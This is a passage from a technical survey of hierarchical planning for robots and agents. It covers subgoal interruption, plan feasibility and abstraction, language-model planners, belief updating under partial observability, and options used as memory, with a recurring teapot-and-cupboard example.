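The interruption theorem applies to a planner that chooses each subgoal on the assumption that it will run to its end, but can then interrupt it. A planner that chooses subgoals on the assumption that it will reconsider at every step might choose different ones from the outset. Liu and Jing separate the effect of interrupting subgoals from the effect of choosing them with reconsideration in mind.

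They use a *termination function* $\beta$ for when a subtask ends and an *interruption function* $\hat\beta$ for when the planner can choose again. Under call-and-return, which they call semi-Markov execution, $\hat\beta = \beta$. Under Markov execution, $\hat\beta = 1$, so the planner chooses again at every step, but the subtask's objective doesn't change. If each new choice also ended the subtask, the actor would only learn one-step tasks. Each subtask also has an *exit reward*. For options, this can be the planner's value for the end state, which has the same effect as the right pseudo-rewards in the two-door room. For goal-conditioned tasks, it can be zero, so the actor ignores what happens after the subtask ends.

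The worked example is a rectangular track around an obstacle. The agent starts next to the bottom right corner and has to reach the top left corner, with a reward of −1 per step. The planner's subgoals are cells exactly five steps away. Half the time, arriving at the bottom left corner moves the agent two cells further up the left corridor, and arriving at the bottom right corner moves it all the way up the right corridor.

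| Planner optimized for | Each subgoal runs to its end | New choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Running subgoals to their end | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

The planner in the top row goes left, which takes 12 steps if nothing happens. If the corner throws the agent forward, it lands one cell beyond its subgoal. Under call-and-return, it walks back and still needs 12 steps. If the planner can choose a new subgoal at that point, the agent carries on and needs 10, so the average is 11. The planner in the bottom row goes right and uses the bottom right corner as a shortcut. If the corner doesn't throw the agent up the corridor, the agent steps off and on again until it does, which takes two steps per try. This route takes 8 steps on average: 1 to reach the corner, 2 for retries and 5 to the goal. This planner does badly under call-and-return, because its first subgoal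 is halfway up the corridor and the agent walks back down to it after being thrown to the top.

The *execution loss* is the one step between −11 and −12, lost by running subgoals to their end with a planner that assumes they will run to their end. The *policy loss* is the three steps between −8 and −11, lost because the planner was optimized for the wrong kind of execution. Liu and Jing point out that the classical theorem deals only with execution loss.

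They prove that, with two levels, the four returns always come in this order, from best (−8) to worst (−14). The proof assumes bounded rewards, some minimum chance that the task ends at each step, fixed policies below the planner, and a planner that is optimal for its kind of execution.

In deeper hierarchies, choosing again at every step is sure to help only if the top task can itself call everything that any task below it can call. Under this *compatibility condition*, the top task can keep any running subtask, so a new choice is never worse than continuing. Without it, the top task has to go through a middle level that has its own reward. Liu and Jing give a counterexample in which reselecting from the top lowers the top task's value, although no subtask ends and no policy changes.

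The two-door room can produce the same effect with three levels. Suppose the top planner can only call "leave the room", and a middle level rewarded for speed picks the door. The near door is shut at first, so the middle level picks the far one. After one step the near door opens. It is then two steps away, and the far door is four. If the walk to the far door runs to its end, the total is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. If the top planner instead chooses again after the first step, it must call "leave the room", the middle level picks the near door, and the total is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. A top planner that could call "walk to the far door" directly would avoid this.

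Liu and Jing's main experiments use Option-Critic, a method that learns the options together with the planner, in a grid of four rooms. In one version, the agent sometimes slips to a random neighbouring cell when it moves, and in the other it sometimes lands on a random free cell anywhere in the grid. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal when this happens with probability one third.

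| Random event | Options | Subgoals run to their end | Same policy, new choice at every step | Planner also trained for choosing at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleport | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Both changes reduced the average in all twelve settings Liu and Jing tried, which also included event probabilities of one sixth and one half. The individual figures are noisy, especially with four options. For instance, the 41.8 has a standard deviation of 35.1 across ten learned policies. The last column reflects more than policy loss, because the options changed along with the planner. When they froze the options before retraining the planner, the agent needed more steps in ten of the twelve settings than the last column shows.

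In a goal-conditioned test, a simulated four-legged robot occasionally jumped to a random place on the map. Letting the trained planner choose at every step raised the robot's success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%. In one run under call-and-return, the robot stood still for 13 steps after a jump, apparently because its old subgoal no longer suited its new position. Without the jumps, the success rate rose only from 91.7% to 94.0%, and two other tasks without random events improved by two to three percentage points. A simulated running task, where the planner chose at every step during a second stage of training, improved by 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, but both gains were smaller than the spread between runs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reacting to unexpected events. Liu and Jing also warn that a planner that has not yet converged may do worse when it chooses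 more often.

### Reasons to stay with a subgoal

Choosing at every step from the start of training worked poorly in the four-room experiments. Early in training the planner's values are mostly noise, so an agent that acts on them at every step keeps changing direction and explores little. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) quotes Ryan, who calls persistence with an option "a kind of off-policy exploration". It also describes an interruption method by Mann and colleagues with a term to keep options from becoming too short.

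Committing to a subgoal also makes credit assignment more stable. If "grasp the teapot" runs to its end, the actor's record contains its own actions and their result. But if the planner switches subgoals halfway and the gripper later closes on the pot anyway, the record includes actions that the grasping policy did not choose, so the reward at the end of the grasp is weak evidence about whether the early actions were good.

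Liu and Jing's solution is to commit while collecting data but to train the planner as if it could choose again at the next step:

$$V(s_t, g_t) \leftarrow R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma \max_{g} V(s_{t+1}, g).$$

During training, the agent may still be carrying out $g_t$ at time $t+1$, but the maximum is over all subgoals. The planner chooses a subgoal at every step only after training. The training data therefore come from a different kind of execution than the one the planner is learning for, which can make the value estimates less reliable.

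None of this reduces the computation needed to call the planner, which is large for a vision-language model. On Liu and Jing's track, the call-and-return planner in the left corridor makes 3 choices. Choosing at every step takes 11 choices on average and saves one step, so it is better only if a choice counts for less than an eighth of a step. The planner that uses the shortcut makes 8 choices and saves four steps, so it is better only if a choice counts for less than four fifths of a step. In the left corridor, a new choice helps only after the agent has been thrown past its subgoal. If something that needs less computation than the planner can detect this, the agent still averages 11 steps with 3 choices.

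## When a plan made of subgoals can be carried out

Suppose a robot with one gripper plans to put a teapot away by grasping it, opening the cupboard and putting it inside. The actor is good at each of these subgoals separately, but it needs the gripper holding the teapot to open the cupboard, so the plan stops at the second subgoal. Choosing a new subgoal at every step might let the robot recover, but a planner that could predict the failure would open the cupboard first. For simplicity, assume that the actor's policy is fixed and that the robot observes everything in the kitchen, so hidden facts cause no failures.

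### What has to be true

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, call a plan *feasible* if the agent is certain to be able to start every option in it. This definition is useful only if the start set $I_g$ contains just the states from which the actor will achieve subgoal $g$. That is stricter than requiring only that the designer allow the option to start in those states.

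The actor must be able to reach the subgoal from where it starts. If the teapot is beyond the arm's reach at the back of the stove, "grasp the teapot" fails even if the rest of the plan is sensible.

Each subgoal must also end in a state from which the actor can achieve the next one. In the cupboard example, the actor achieves "grasp" but then cannot achieve "open" because its gripper is full.

The planner's description of the kitchen must keep every distinction that affects whether a plan succeeds. Suppose the planner works with short statements such as "the lower shelf is empty". The lower shelf has 15 centimetres of clearance, the upper shelf has 30, and the teapot is 20 centimetres tall. The robot's cameras can measure these heights, but if the planner's statements leave them out, the planner can't distinguish the upper shelf, where the teapot fits, from the lower one, where it doesn't.

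Finally, success must not depend on how the actor achieved the previous subgoal. Suppose the robot runs on a power cable and the planner's description records only that it is "at the shelf". If the robot came straight from the stove, it has enough cable left to reach up, but if it went around the table, it doesn't. In a Markov world the route can matter only through the present state, in this case the slack in the cable, so this failure always involves a distinction missing from the planner's description too. A missing distinction doesn't always cause this failure, though. The shelves keep their heights whatever the robot did earlier, so a planner can learn from experience that the lower shelf never works for this pot. But no single success rate for reaching up is correct, because the rate depends on the route, just as the rate for carrying a pot depended on whether it was full or empty.

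Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, call an abstraction *Markovian* if an action's effect on an abstract state never depends on how that state was reached. In their example, a robot moves blocks and the abstract state omits what the gripper holds. This abstraction is not Markovian, because "place the block" moves the block only if the robot has already picked it up. They prove that, in deterministic and fully observed problems, an abstraction is Markovian if it keeps every fact that appears in any action's precondition.

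For a real robot, the list of such facts is very long. Srivastava and colleagues describe a robot emptying a dishwasher, with a planner that is given the position of every dish. The plan may still include picking up a plate when a spatula blocks every way of grasping it. Whether the spatula is in the way depends on the position of the robot's base, the shape of the arm and the path of the movement. Instead of listing these facts, a designer could give each action a chance of failing, but would then have to work out the action's possible outcomes. Because the description leaves out how the arm moves, those outcomes would include broken dishes throughout the kitchen after every movement.

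### Deriving the symbols from the skills

Konidaris and colleagues avoid guessing which facts matter by starting from the skills. Define the *image* of a subgoal as the set of states in which the actor might end up, given a set $X$ of states in which it might start:

$$\mathrm{Im}(X, g) = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s, g) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in X \,\}.$$

Let $Z_0$ be the set of possible starting states for the whole plan $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, and let $Z_i = \mathrm{Im}(Z_{i-1}, g_i)$. The plan is feasible exactly when

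$$Z_{i-1} \subseteq I_{g_i} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In the teapot example, the image of "grasp" contains only states with a full gripper and a closed cupboard. None of these states is in the start set of "open the cupboard", so the planner rejects the plan before the robot moves. A plan that opens the cupboard first passes every test. The same test applies to the goal, which Konidaris and colleagues treat as an extra option that does nothing and can start only in a goal state.

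Because the test is necessary and sufficient, a planner needs only symbols for the start sets and a way to compute the images. It needs a symbol for clearance if the actor's success at placing the pot depends on clearance, but it doesn't need one for the colour of the wall. The right symbols therefore depend on the actor, and they change if the actor learns to tilt the pot into low spaces.

Konidaris and colleagues built such a model for a simulated playroom with a 33-dimensional state, and an off-the-shelf planner then solved the problem in milliseconds. They also had a physical robot learn its own symbols from sensor data. One symbol meant that the cupboard door was open, and the robot needed it to tell whether it could pick up a bottle inside.

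Computing images can be arbitrarily hard, because an option might send each start state to an unrelated end state. It is easy for *subgoal options*, which end in much the same set of states wherever they start. The planner can then replace all of an option's images with one *effect set*, which contains every state in which the option can end. It draws an arrow from $g_i$ to $g_j$ if the effect set of $g_i$ lies inside the start set of $g_j$. With 20 subgoals, this takes 400 comparisons. Any path along the arrows is then a feasible plan, provided the robot can start the first subgoal.

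An actor that grasps the teapot from whichever side is nearer does not fit this scheme. It may always get the handle from the left and the body from the right, so whether it can pour afterwards depends on where it stood. Splitting the option into "grasp from the left" and "grasp from the right", each with its own effect set, solves this problem. Most skills also change only part of the world. Grasping the teapot doesn't close the cupboard, so the image has to combine the pot's new position with the existing state of the cupboard door. Konidaris and colleagues handle this by listing the variables that each option changes.

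In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022) object to relying on uniform end states. Their robot presses buttons, using a stick for those out of reach. It should grip the stick lower when the buttons are far away, and higher when the stick's holder would block a low grip. If the actor always grips the stick in the same place, the planner's model is simple but some tasks can't be solved. They therefore have the planner give the actor a specific target state, including a grip chosen with later steps in mind.

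Strict feasibility is also demanding because it requires certain success. The actor that ends up holding the pot after 78% of its grasps has no state from which it always succeeds, so no plan that includes its grasp is strictly feasible. In a second version of the theory, Konidaris and colleagues replace the sets with probability distributions, so the planner can compute a plan's probability of success and expected reward.

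### Filling in an abstract plan

Many classical planners simplify a problem by ignoring some preconditions, find an abstract plan, and then fill in the details. If the abstract level ignores that the gripper must be empty to open the cupboard, then "grasp the teapot, open the cupboard, put the teapot inside" is a valid plan. The lower level can make this plan work, though clumsily, by adding steps to put the teapot on the counter before opening the cupboard and grasp it again afterward.

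*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) says that a hierarchy has this property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, every abstract solution can be turned into a detailed one without going back to choose a different abstract plan. This is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every abstract solution. Suppose the task is to put the 20-centimetre teapot on any shelf. A detailed solution exists because the pot fits on the upper shelf. But the planner can't tell the shelves apart, so it also accepts a plan that uses the lower one, which has only 15 centimetres of space, and no extra steps can make that plan work.

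Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* calls the downward refinement property a strong requirement that hierarchies do not often meet in practice. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) notes that the property is especially hard to satisfy in robotics, because learned abstractions usually lose geometric information. It requires only that each abstract action have its stated effect from at least one state that satisfies the preconditions, whereas downward refinement requires this from every such state. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) requires much more than this, a formal correspondence between the abstract model and the detailed one. The correspondence guarantees that the agent can refine and execute its abstract plans, but a designer has to specify both models.

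*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) extends downward refinement to policies, so that it covers actions with chance outcomes. For every abstract policy that solves the abstract problem, there must be a detailed policy that solves the real problem while following the abstract policy. Following it means that each step either stays in the same abstract state or moves to one that the abstract policy allows. A policy solves a problem if it reaches the goal with probability 1. A policy that might drop a pot can still meet this condition if the robot can pick the pot up and try again, but not if the pot might break.

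Without the property, the planner has to search. Silver and colleagues do this with two loops. The outer loop proposes abstract plans, and the inner loop simulates the actor with various target states for each step. If no target works, the outer loop proposes another plan. In one of their button tasks, the planner first tries to press both buttons directly, which fails because its symbols don't record which buttons are within reach. A later plan uses a stick. The first grip causes a collision, but the next one works. The method did better than six alternatives in four simulated domains, but it needs an exact, deterministic simulator. It also tries a limited number of targets per step, so it can miss a plan that would have worked.

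Bacchus and Yang calculated how much work this search takes. Let $p$ be the probability that a plan can be refined to the next level down, and $B$ the number of possible refinements of each plan. With only a planner and an actor, the extra work comes mostly from plans that fail before one succeeds, so it increases as $p$ falls. With many levels, the extra work is greatest at intermediate values of $p$. When $p$ is below $1/B$, few plans get past the first levels, so the planner wastes little work on them, and when $p$ is close to 1, few plans fail. In between, a plan that cannot succeed may pass several levels before it fails, and each additional level multiplies the wasted work by roughly $pB$. For example, if $B = 10$ and $p = 0.5$, the wasted work grows about fivefold with each level.

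This calculation assumes that the gaps in a plan can be filled independently of one another. Its result agrees with Bacchus and Yang's experiments with two planners, in which abstraction sped up the search only if most abstract plans could be refined, and sometimes slowed it down otherwise. It also suggests that a planner should deal with the most likely causes of failure near the top of the hierarchy. For example, it should check whether the teapot fits on the shelf before working out how to hold the handle.

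### What a subgoal can reach and what it must reach

Some plans can be accepted or rejected without this search. Srivastava and colleagues credit the idea to Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, who distinguished two kinds of uncertainty about the result of a high-level action. The first is outside the agent's control, such as whether the teapot slips, and a safe plan must allow for every outcome. The second, which they called *angelic*, comes from choices the agent has yet to make. "Put the teapot on a shelf" leaves open which shelf, so the agent can choose whichever suits the rest of the plan.

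The exact set of states that an agent can reach by some way of carrying out a high-level action $h$ is usually too complicated to compute, so the planner works with a set that is too small and one that is too large:

$$\mathrm{Reach}^-(s,h) \subseteq \mathrm{Reach}(s,h) \subseteq \mathrm{Reach}^+(s,h).$$

Suppose the planner has confirmed that the teapot fits on the upper shelf but has not checked the lower one. For "put the teapot on a shelf", the smaller set contains only states with the teapot on the upper shelf, while the larger set includes both shelves. If the goal is to have the teapot on any shelf, the smaller set contains a goal state, so the plan certainly works and the planner can commit to it. If the goal is to have the teapot in the next room, even the larger set contains no goal state, so the planner can discard the plan. If the goal is to have the teapot on the lower shelf,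 only the larger set contains a goal state, so the planner has to examine the plan in more detail. Every high-level plan whose smaller set contains a goal state can be filled in with detailed steps that reach the goal, so a planner that accepts only such plans gets downward refinement automatically.

Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, add costs by treating a high-level action as a set of detailed plans and computing lower and upper bounds on the lowest cost among them. A finite upper bound proves that a detailed plan exists from every state in the starting set, and an infinite lower bound proves that none exists from any of them. If using either the upper shelf or the cupboard would complete the task, and the shelf takes at most 30 seconds while the cupboard takes at least 40, the planner can rule out the cupboard without working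 out any movements.

Vega-Brown and Roy prove that this never discards the best plan, as long as the bounds are correct and refining an action loses none of its detailed plans. In puzzles where a robot must press switches to open doors, they found near-optimal routes among $10^{13}$ states. They derived their bounds from the geometry of each domain, which is much harder for a gripper and a teapot. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* uses such bounds in an algorithm that finds hierarchically optimal plans exponentially faster than earlier algorithms.

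With a fixed actor, the angelic assumption can fail. If $g_2$ follows $g_1$, the angelic test asks whether *some* result of $g_1$ is a good start for $g_2$. The test of Konidaris and colleagues asks whether *every* result is:

$$\mathrm{Reach}(s,g_1) \cap I_{g_2} \neq \varnothing \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \mathrm{Im}(\{s\},g_1) \subseteq I_{g_2}.$$

An actor that always uses the nearest shelf will not use the upper one just because the next subgoal requires it. The planner can choose the shelf by naming it in the subgoal, as it did when "leave the room" became "leave by door $d$", but it cannot control whether the pot slips.

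### Feasibility and language-model planners

SayCan, the system from 2022, multiplies the language model's score for each subgoal by the value of the matching skill. If a skill earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its value is the probability that it succeeds from the current state:

$$\text{score}(g) = p_{\text{language}}(g \mid \text{task, steps so far}) \times p_{\text{success}}(g \mid s).$$

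The second factor can capture distinctions not expressed in the planner's words. For example, a value function that takes the robot's observations as input can give "put the teapot on the lower shelf" a low score without any symbol for height.

But the product covers only the next subgoal. Suppose that, for the cupboard task, the language model gives "grasp the teapot" 0.6 and "open the cupboard" 0.3, and the actor's chances of success are 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.48 and 0.27, so the robot grasps the pot. Once it is holding the pot, its chance of opening the cupboard is close to zero. SayCan scores the skills again after each step, so the robot may put the pot down and recover, provided the language model gives that step a reasonable score. The first scores did not reflect the problem, because a high chance of achieving a subgoal is little evidence that its end state suits the next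 one.

Chen and colleagues learn the conditions for each step from demonstrations. Their system, BISON, translates recorded robot movements into symbolic steps and works backwards from the goal to find what had to be true before each one. This produces a list of rules, such as "if the robot holds an object and is at the object's destination, place the object there." During execution, BISON recomputes the symbols from what the robot observes and applies a rule only if its conditions hold. In eight simulated environments, it solved longer tasks with more objects than vision-language-action models and other end-to-end methods could. Its symbolic level alone can handle 10,000 objects in under a minute, which suggests that finding a long abstract plan is no longer the main difficulty. BISON still depends on symbols that must be supplied or learned. If no symbol covers height, a rule for placing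 a pot on a shelf can apply even when the pot is too tall to fit.

Another approach is to let an actor try the plans. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write plans at three levels of detail for text-based household tasks and science experiments. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, attempted each task several times with each plan. They then trained a planner on the plans with the highest average reward, preferring the less detailed plan in a tie, and refined the planner with further trials. A plan that fails for any of the four reasons scores badly, so nobody has to write down preconditions. But the score doesn't show which step was at fault. The trials also take place during training, so they don't test whether a new plan suits the room the agent is in now.

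The table gives success rates on the set of household tasks that resembled the training tasks. The third column of results is for an earlier method that also selects plans by trial, but always at a single level of detail.

| Actor | No plan | Plan from untrained GPT-4o | Trained planner, one level | Trained planner, adaptive detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 22.1% | 50.0% | 54.3% |
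| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 56.4% | 82.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 40.7% | 76.4% | 84.3% |

On these tasks, all five actors that Tan and colleagues tested did worse with plans from untrained GPT-4o than with no plan. The same kind of plan helped all five on the corresponding science tasks, so an untested plan is not always harmful. The trained planners helped actors other than the one that had run the trials, but Tan and colleagues deliberately chose actors of similar ability, because a plan with the right amount of detail for one model may be redundant for a stronger one. The gains are also an imperfect measure of feasibility, because the trained planner learned in part from plans that GPT-4o wrote with access to correct solutions, and because the success rates are for whole tasks, not for the share of proposed subgoals that the actor could carry out.

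## What the planner cannot observe

The feasibility tests above assume that the robot observes everything in the kitchen. In practice, a planner often has to choose a subgoal without observing whether the actor reached the last one. Even if it observes that a grasp failed, its observations may not show whether the pot slipped by chance or the gripper is worn out.

### Four sources of ignorance

Sensors can miss part of the state. A camera does not show how heavy a teapot is, so an actor that relies on the same camera as the planner lacks that information too. But the planner can lack information even when the actor observes the full state, because the planner's summary of the state is poor, the actor's abilities are unknown, or an event occurs while a subgoal is running.

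The planner in He and colleagues' model knows only what the Reporter describes, so a summary such as "pot in hand" leaves it unable to tell whether to empty the pot before putting it away. A summary can also mislead the planner. Hu and colleagues gave their planner a camera image. Adding a plain text description of the image lowered the success rate from 69.2% to 62.8% on tasks with indirect instructions, such as moving the item a monkey can eat, and from 38.8% to 35.7% on long tasks. When a model first marked each object's position in the image and then wrote the description, success on long tasks rose to 47.9%. The positions came from the same image, so the planner already had this information but had not been using it.

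Even when the summary is complete, the planner may not know how good the actor is. The high-level transition model $P_z(s' \mid s, g)$ depends on $z$, the pair of environment dynamics and actor policy. A planner that knows $z$ faces an MDP, but one that doesn't faces a POMDP with hidden state $(s, z)$, even though it observes $s$. Unlike the positions of objects, $z$ stays the same from one episode to the next, so evidence about it accumulates. Hu and colleagues had a model summarize ten earlier episodes of a task into short notes on what the actor could do. With these notes, success on long tasks rose from 52.4% to 60.0%, while a summary of the current episode alone gave 50.1%. Because the ten episodes were of the same task, some of the gain may reflect knowledge of the task rather than of the actor.

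The planner usually receives no information until a subgoal ends, so it can miss events that happen during the subgoal. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents 16 simulated robot-arm tasks that require memory. In one, some cubes light up briefly while the robot presses a button, and the robot must then pick up those cubes. The actor can observe the lights, but a planner that receives only a picture taken afterwards cannot determine which cubes lit up.

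If the planner knew $z$ and received the complete state at the end of each subgoal, missing such events would not hurt its decisions, because in a Markov world the past affects the future only through the present state. Here the complete state would have to record which cubes lit up. Missing an event can therefore hurt the planner's decisions when the report omits the event's consequences or when the event was evidence about the actor.

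### Updating a belief after a failed grasp

Suppose a sound gripper grasps the teapot with probability 0.9 and a worn one with probability 0.4. The planner starts with a belief of 0.2 that the gripper is worn. After a grasp, the Reporter's message is "held" with probability 0.95 if the gripper holds the pot and 0.10 if it doesn't. The planner updates its belief about the state and the actor together:

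$$b'(s', z) \;\propto\; O(o \mid s') \sum_s P_z(s' \mid s, g)\, b(s, z).$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state $s'$ after the grasp, and $O(o \mid s')$ weights that probability by how likely the report is in that state. If the report is "not held", the four possibilities work out as follows.

| Gripper | Pot | Probability before the report | Probability of "not held" | Product | Belief after the report |
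|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Held | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| Sound | Not held | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.33 |
| Worn | Held | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Worn | Not held | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 | 0.49 |

The products add up to 0.22, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The belief that the gripper is worn has risen from 0.2 to about 0.51, and the gripper holds the pot with probability about 0.18 despite the report.

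What the planner should do next depends on the cost of a mistake. As before, let a held pot be worth 10, a dropped one −20 and a request for help 4.5. An empty gripper is worth 0, and the planner has time for only one more subgoal. If it orders another grasp, the gripper first opens, which drops the pot if the gripper was holding it. If the pot is not held, the gripper is worn with probability 0.6, so a new attempt succeeds with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. Trying again immediately is worth

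$$0.18 \times (-20) + 0.82 \times 0.6 \times 10 \approx 1.3.$$

Carrying on as if the pot were held is worth 1.8, so asking for help is better than either. Looking again first is better still. A second "not held" report reduces the probability that the pot is held to about 0.01, and a new grasp is then worth 5.7. If the second report is "held", that probability rises to 0.68, and carrying on is worth 6.8. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each report, is about 6.0, so the planner should look again unless the penalty for looking exceeds about 1.5.

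This calculation assumes that the errors in the two reports are independent. If the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the pot, a second look from the same place will probably repeat the mistake, so the robot should move the camera first. The calculation also requires an accurate error rate for the Reporter. If the Reporter misses 30% of held pots instead of 5%, the pot is held with probability 0.57 after the first "not held", and a planner that simply tries again will drop it more often than not.

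By looking again, the planner learns more about the pot than about the gripper. No matter how often it looks, its belief that the gripper is worn cannot rise above 0.6, the correct value when the pot is certainly not held. Another grasp is a better test. If the planner were certain that two grasps had failed, its belief would be 0.9. A third attempt would then succeed with probability 0.45 and be worth 4.5, so the planner might as well ask for help.

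A planner can lose useful information when it doesn't observe what happens during a subgoal. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the actor may try up to three times and the planner learns for certain that it ended up with the pot. If the planner learns nothing else, its belief that the gripper is worn falls from 0.2 to 0.16. If it also learns that the first two attempts failed, that belief rises to 0.8. The pot is in the same place either way, but in the second case the planner should expect the next grasp to be much less likely to succeed.

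Planners can use beliefs to decide when a subgoal may start. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) gives each trained skill a set of beliefs from which it can start and a set it should bring about. "Carry the pot" might require 95% confidence that the gripper holds the pot. A plan can then include a second look, which makes the planner more confident without moving anything.

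In a real home, even listing the possibilities is hard. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) has a language model propose where hidden objects might be and what an ambiguous instruction might mean. The system removes proposals that conflict with new observations, then searches for the best next action. *Grounded in Imagination* (2026) stores the belief as questions and answers in ordinary language, and the planner revises them each round.

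### Why a policy needs memory

A policy without memory responds in the same way to two states that look alike. Suppose the states are equally likely, "up" earns 1 in one of them and −1 in the other, and "down" does the reverse. If the policy chooses "up" with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[p - (1-p)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-p) - p\bigr] = 0,$$

whatever the value of $p$. A policy that remembers an earlier clue can earn 1 every time.

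Dai and colleagues designed all their tasks so that the same image can require different actions depending on what happened earlier. A vision-language-action model that saw only the current image succeeded in 17.9% of episodes, while the best version with memory succeeded in 44.5%. On a real robot, the model without memory succeeded in 4 of 40 trials and the one with memory in 25 of 40. Memory matters much less when the scene shows everything the planner needs. In Hu and colleagues' table-top tasks, a planner with a one-step history succeeded on 59.9% of long tasks, and a planner with the whole episode's history succeeded on 59.0%.

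Remembering everything soon becomes impractical. As *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) points out, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and a belief needs an entry for every state. Many memory methods are therefore designed to keep only what later decisions will need.

### Using options as memory

Steckelmacher, Roijers and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets*, use the choice of option as memory. Their robot carries objects one at a time from a green terminal and a blue terminal to a central point. When one terminal runs out, the other refills, so the robot should switch. A screen at each terminal shows whether it is full, but the robot can read the screen only from a few centimetres away. Back at the centre, where it has to choose a terminal, it can't see where it came from or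 what the screen showed.

The solution is to give the robot two options for returning from the green terminal. Both send the same motor commands, but the robot uses one when the terminal was full and the other when it was empty. At the centre, "go to green" is available only after the "full" version. The previous option thus records whether the terminal was full over a journey of almost a hundred primitive actions.

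An ordinary start set contains states. Steckelmacher and colleagues replace it with an *option-observation initiation set*, which contains pairs of a current observation and a previous option:

$$I_g \subseteq \Omega \times (G \cup \{\varnothing\}).$$

Here $G$ is the set of options and $\varnothing$ stands for the start of the episode. The planner's policy receives only the current observation, and a filter removes the options that are not allowed to follow the previous option. Neither the planner's policy nor the options' policies need any other memory.

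Options with these start sets can represent any policy that a *finite state controller* can. Such a controller has a fixed number of nodes. Each node specifies an action, or a probability for every action, and the next node depends on the current node and the new observation. The proof creates one option for every ordered pair of nodes $(m, n)$. That option takes node $n$'s action for one step and then stops, and it can start only after an option that ended in node $m$. The planner chooses it with the probability that the controller would move from $m$ to $n$ given the current observation. A controller with 10 nodes needs 100 such options, plus 10 for the first step. Longer options can greatly reduce this number, and the robot needed only 12.

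A second theorem shows that ordinary options cannot always do this. For example, an agent may have to alternate between outputs A and B while its observation never changes. Without memory, an option has the same action probabilities at every step, and the planner has the same option probabilities at every choice, so the agent cannot alternate reliably. The theorem covers only options whose policies depend only on the current observation. A semi-Markov option, whose policy can also depend on its actions since it started, could output A and then B, and the planner could repeat it.

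In the experiment, the robot received a reward of 2 for reaching a full terminal and −2 for reaching an empty one. It had four options for each of the three destinations. The start sets did not contain the solution, so the agent had to learn which option should stand for which fact. It reached the level of an expert policy, but failed with ordinary start sets. A recurrent network, which carries a learned internal memory from step to step, also learned the task with the same options, but needed more than twice as many episodes. The learning curves come from a simulator, which Steckelmacher and colleagues checked with two runs of 1,000 episodes on the real robot. The robot had no gripper, so it did not actually carry objects.

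The agent can also learn the options' policies. In a text-copying task that required skipping repeated letters, it learned two options from scratch, and the only restriction was that one of them could not follow itself. It also did well on average with 16 options and randomly chosen start sets, though some runs took much longer. In a maze where three early signals indicate which of eight exits is correct, an agent with 14 hand-made options learned the optimal policy. An agent with four options could reach only half of the exits, but it did better than one with 14 options and ordinary start sets.

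The method is meant for tasks that divide into fully observable subtasks, and the designer has to decide how many options to provide. The memory holds a label rather than a probability. If the robot misreads a screen, it chooses the wrong return option and treats the misreading as fact when it reaches the centre. In the gripper example, a label could record that the last report was "not held", but it could not represent a belief of 0.51 unless the designer added separate options for different levels of belief.

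A more direct approach is to give the planner's policy the previous option as an input, as *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) does. *SOAP-RL* (Ishida and Henriques, 2024) does this too, and also learns the options. In the standard framework, once an option stops, the planner chooses the next one without regard to the last, so it loses any information in the old choice. In SOAP, the probability of the next option depends on the current one at every step. The algorithm keeps a probability for each option given the agent's past, and passes credit for later rewards back through the whole sequence of choices.

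The test environment is a corridor where the colour of the first cell determines whether the agent should go up or down at the far end. The table gives average scores over five runs, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and the best agent scores 1.

| Agent | 3 cells | 10 cells | 20 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Option-Critic | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
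| Options assigned with hindsight | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| SOAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The hindsight method, which Ishida and Henriques also developed, uses the whole episode during training to infer which option fits each step. When the agent acts, it can use only what has happened so far, which may be why the method fails in long corridors. SOAP trains on the same information the agent will have when it acts.

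SOAP had no advantage where memory was unnecessary. It scored 0.89 on Atari games and 0.93 on simulated body-control tasks, while the agent without memory scored 0.93 and 0.97. Ishida and Henriques note that SOAP needed many samples even in the corridor, and that a small set of discrete options can hold much less information than the internal state of a recurrent network or a transformer.

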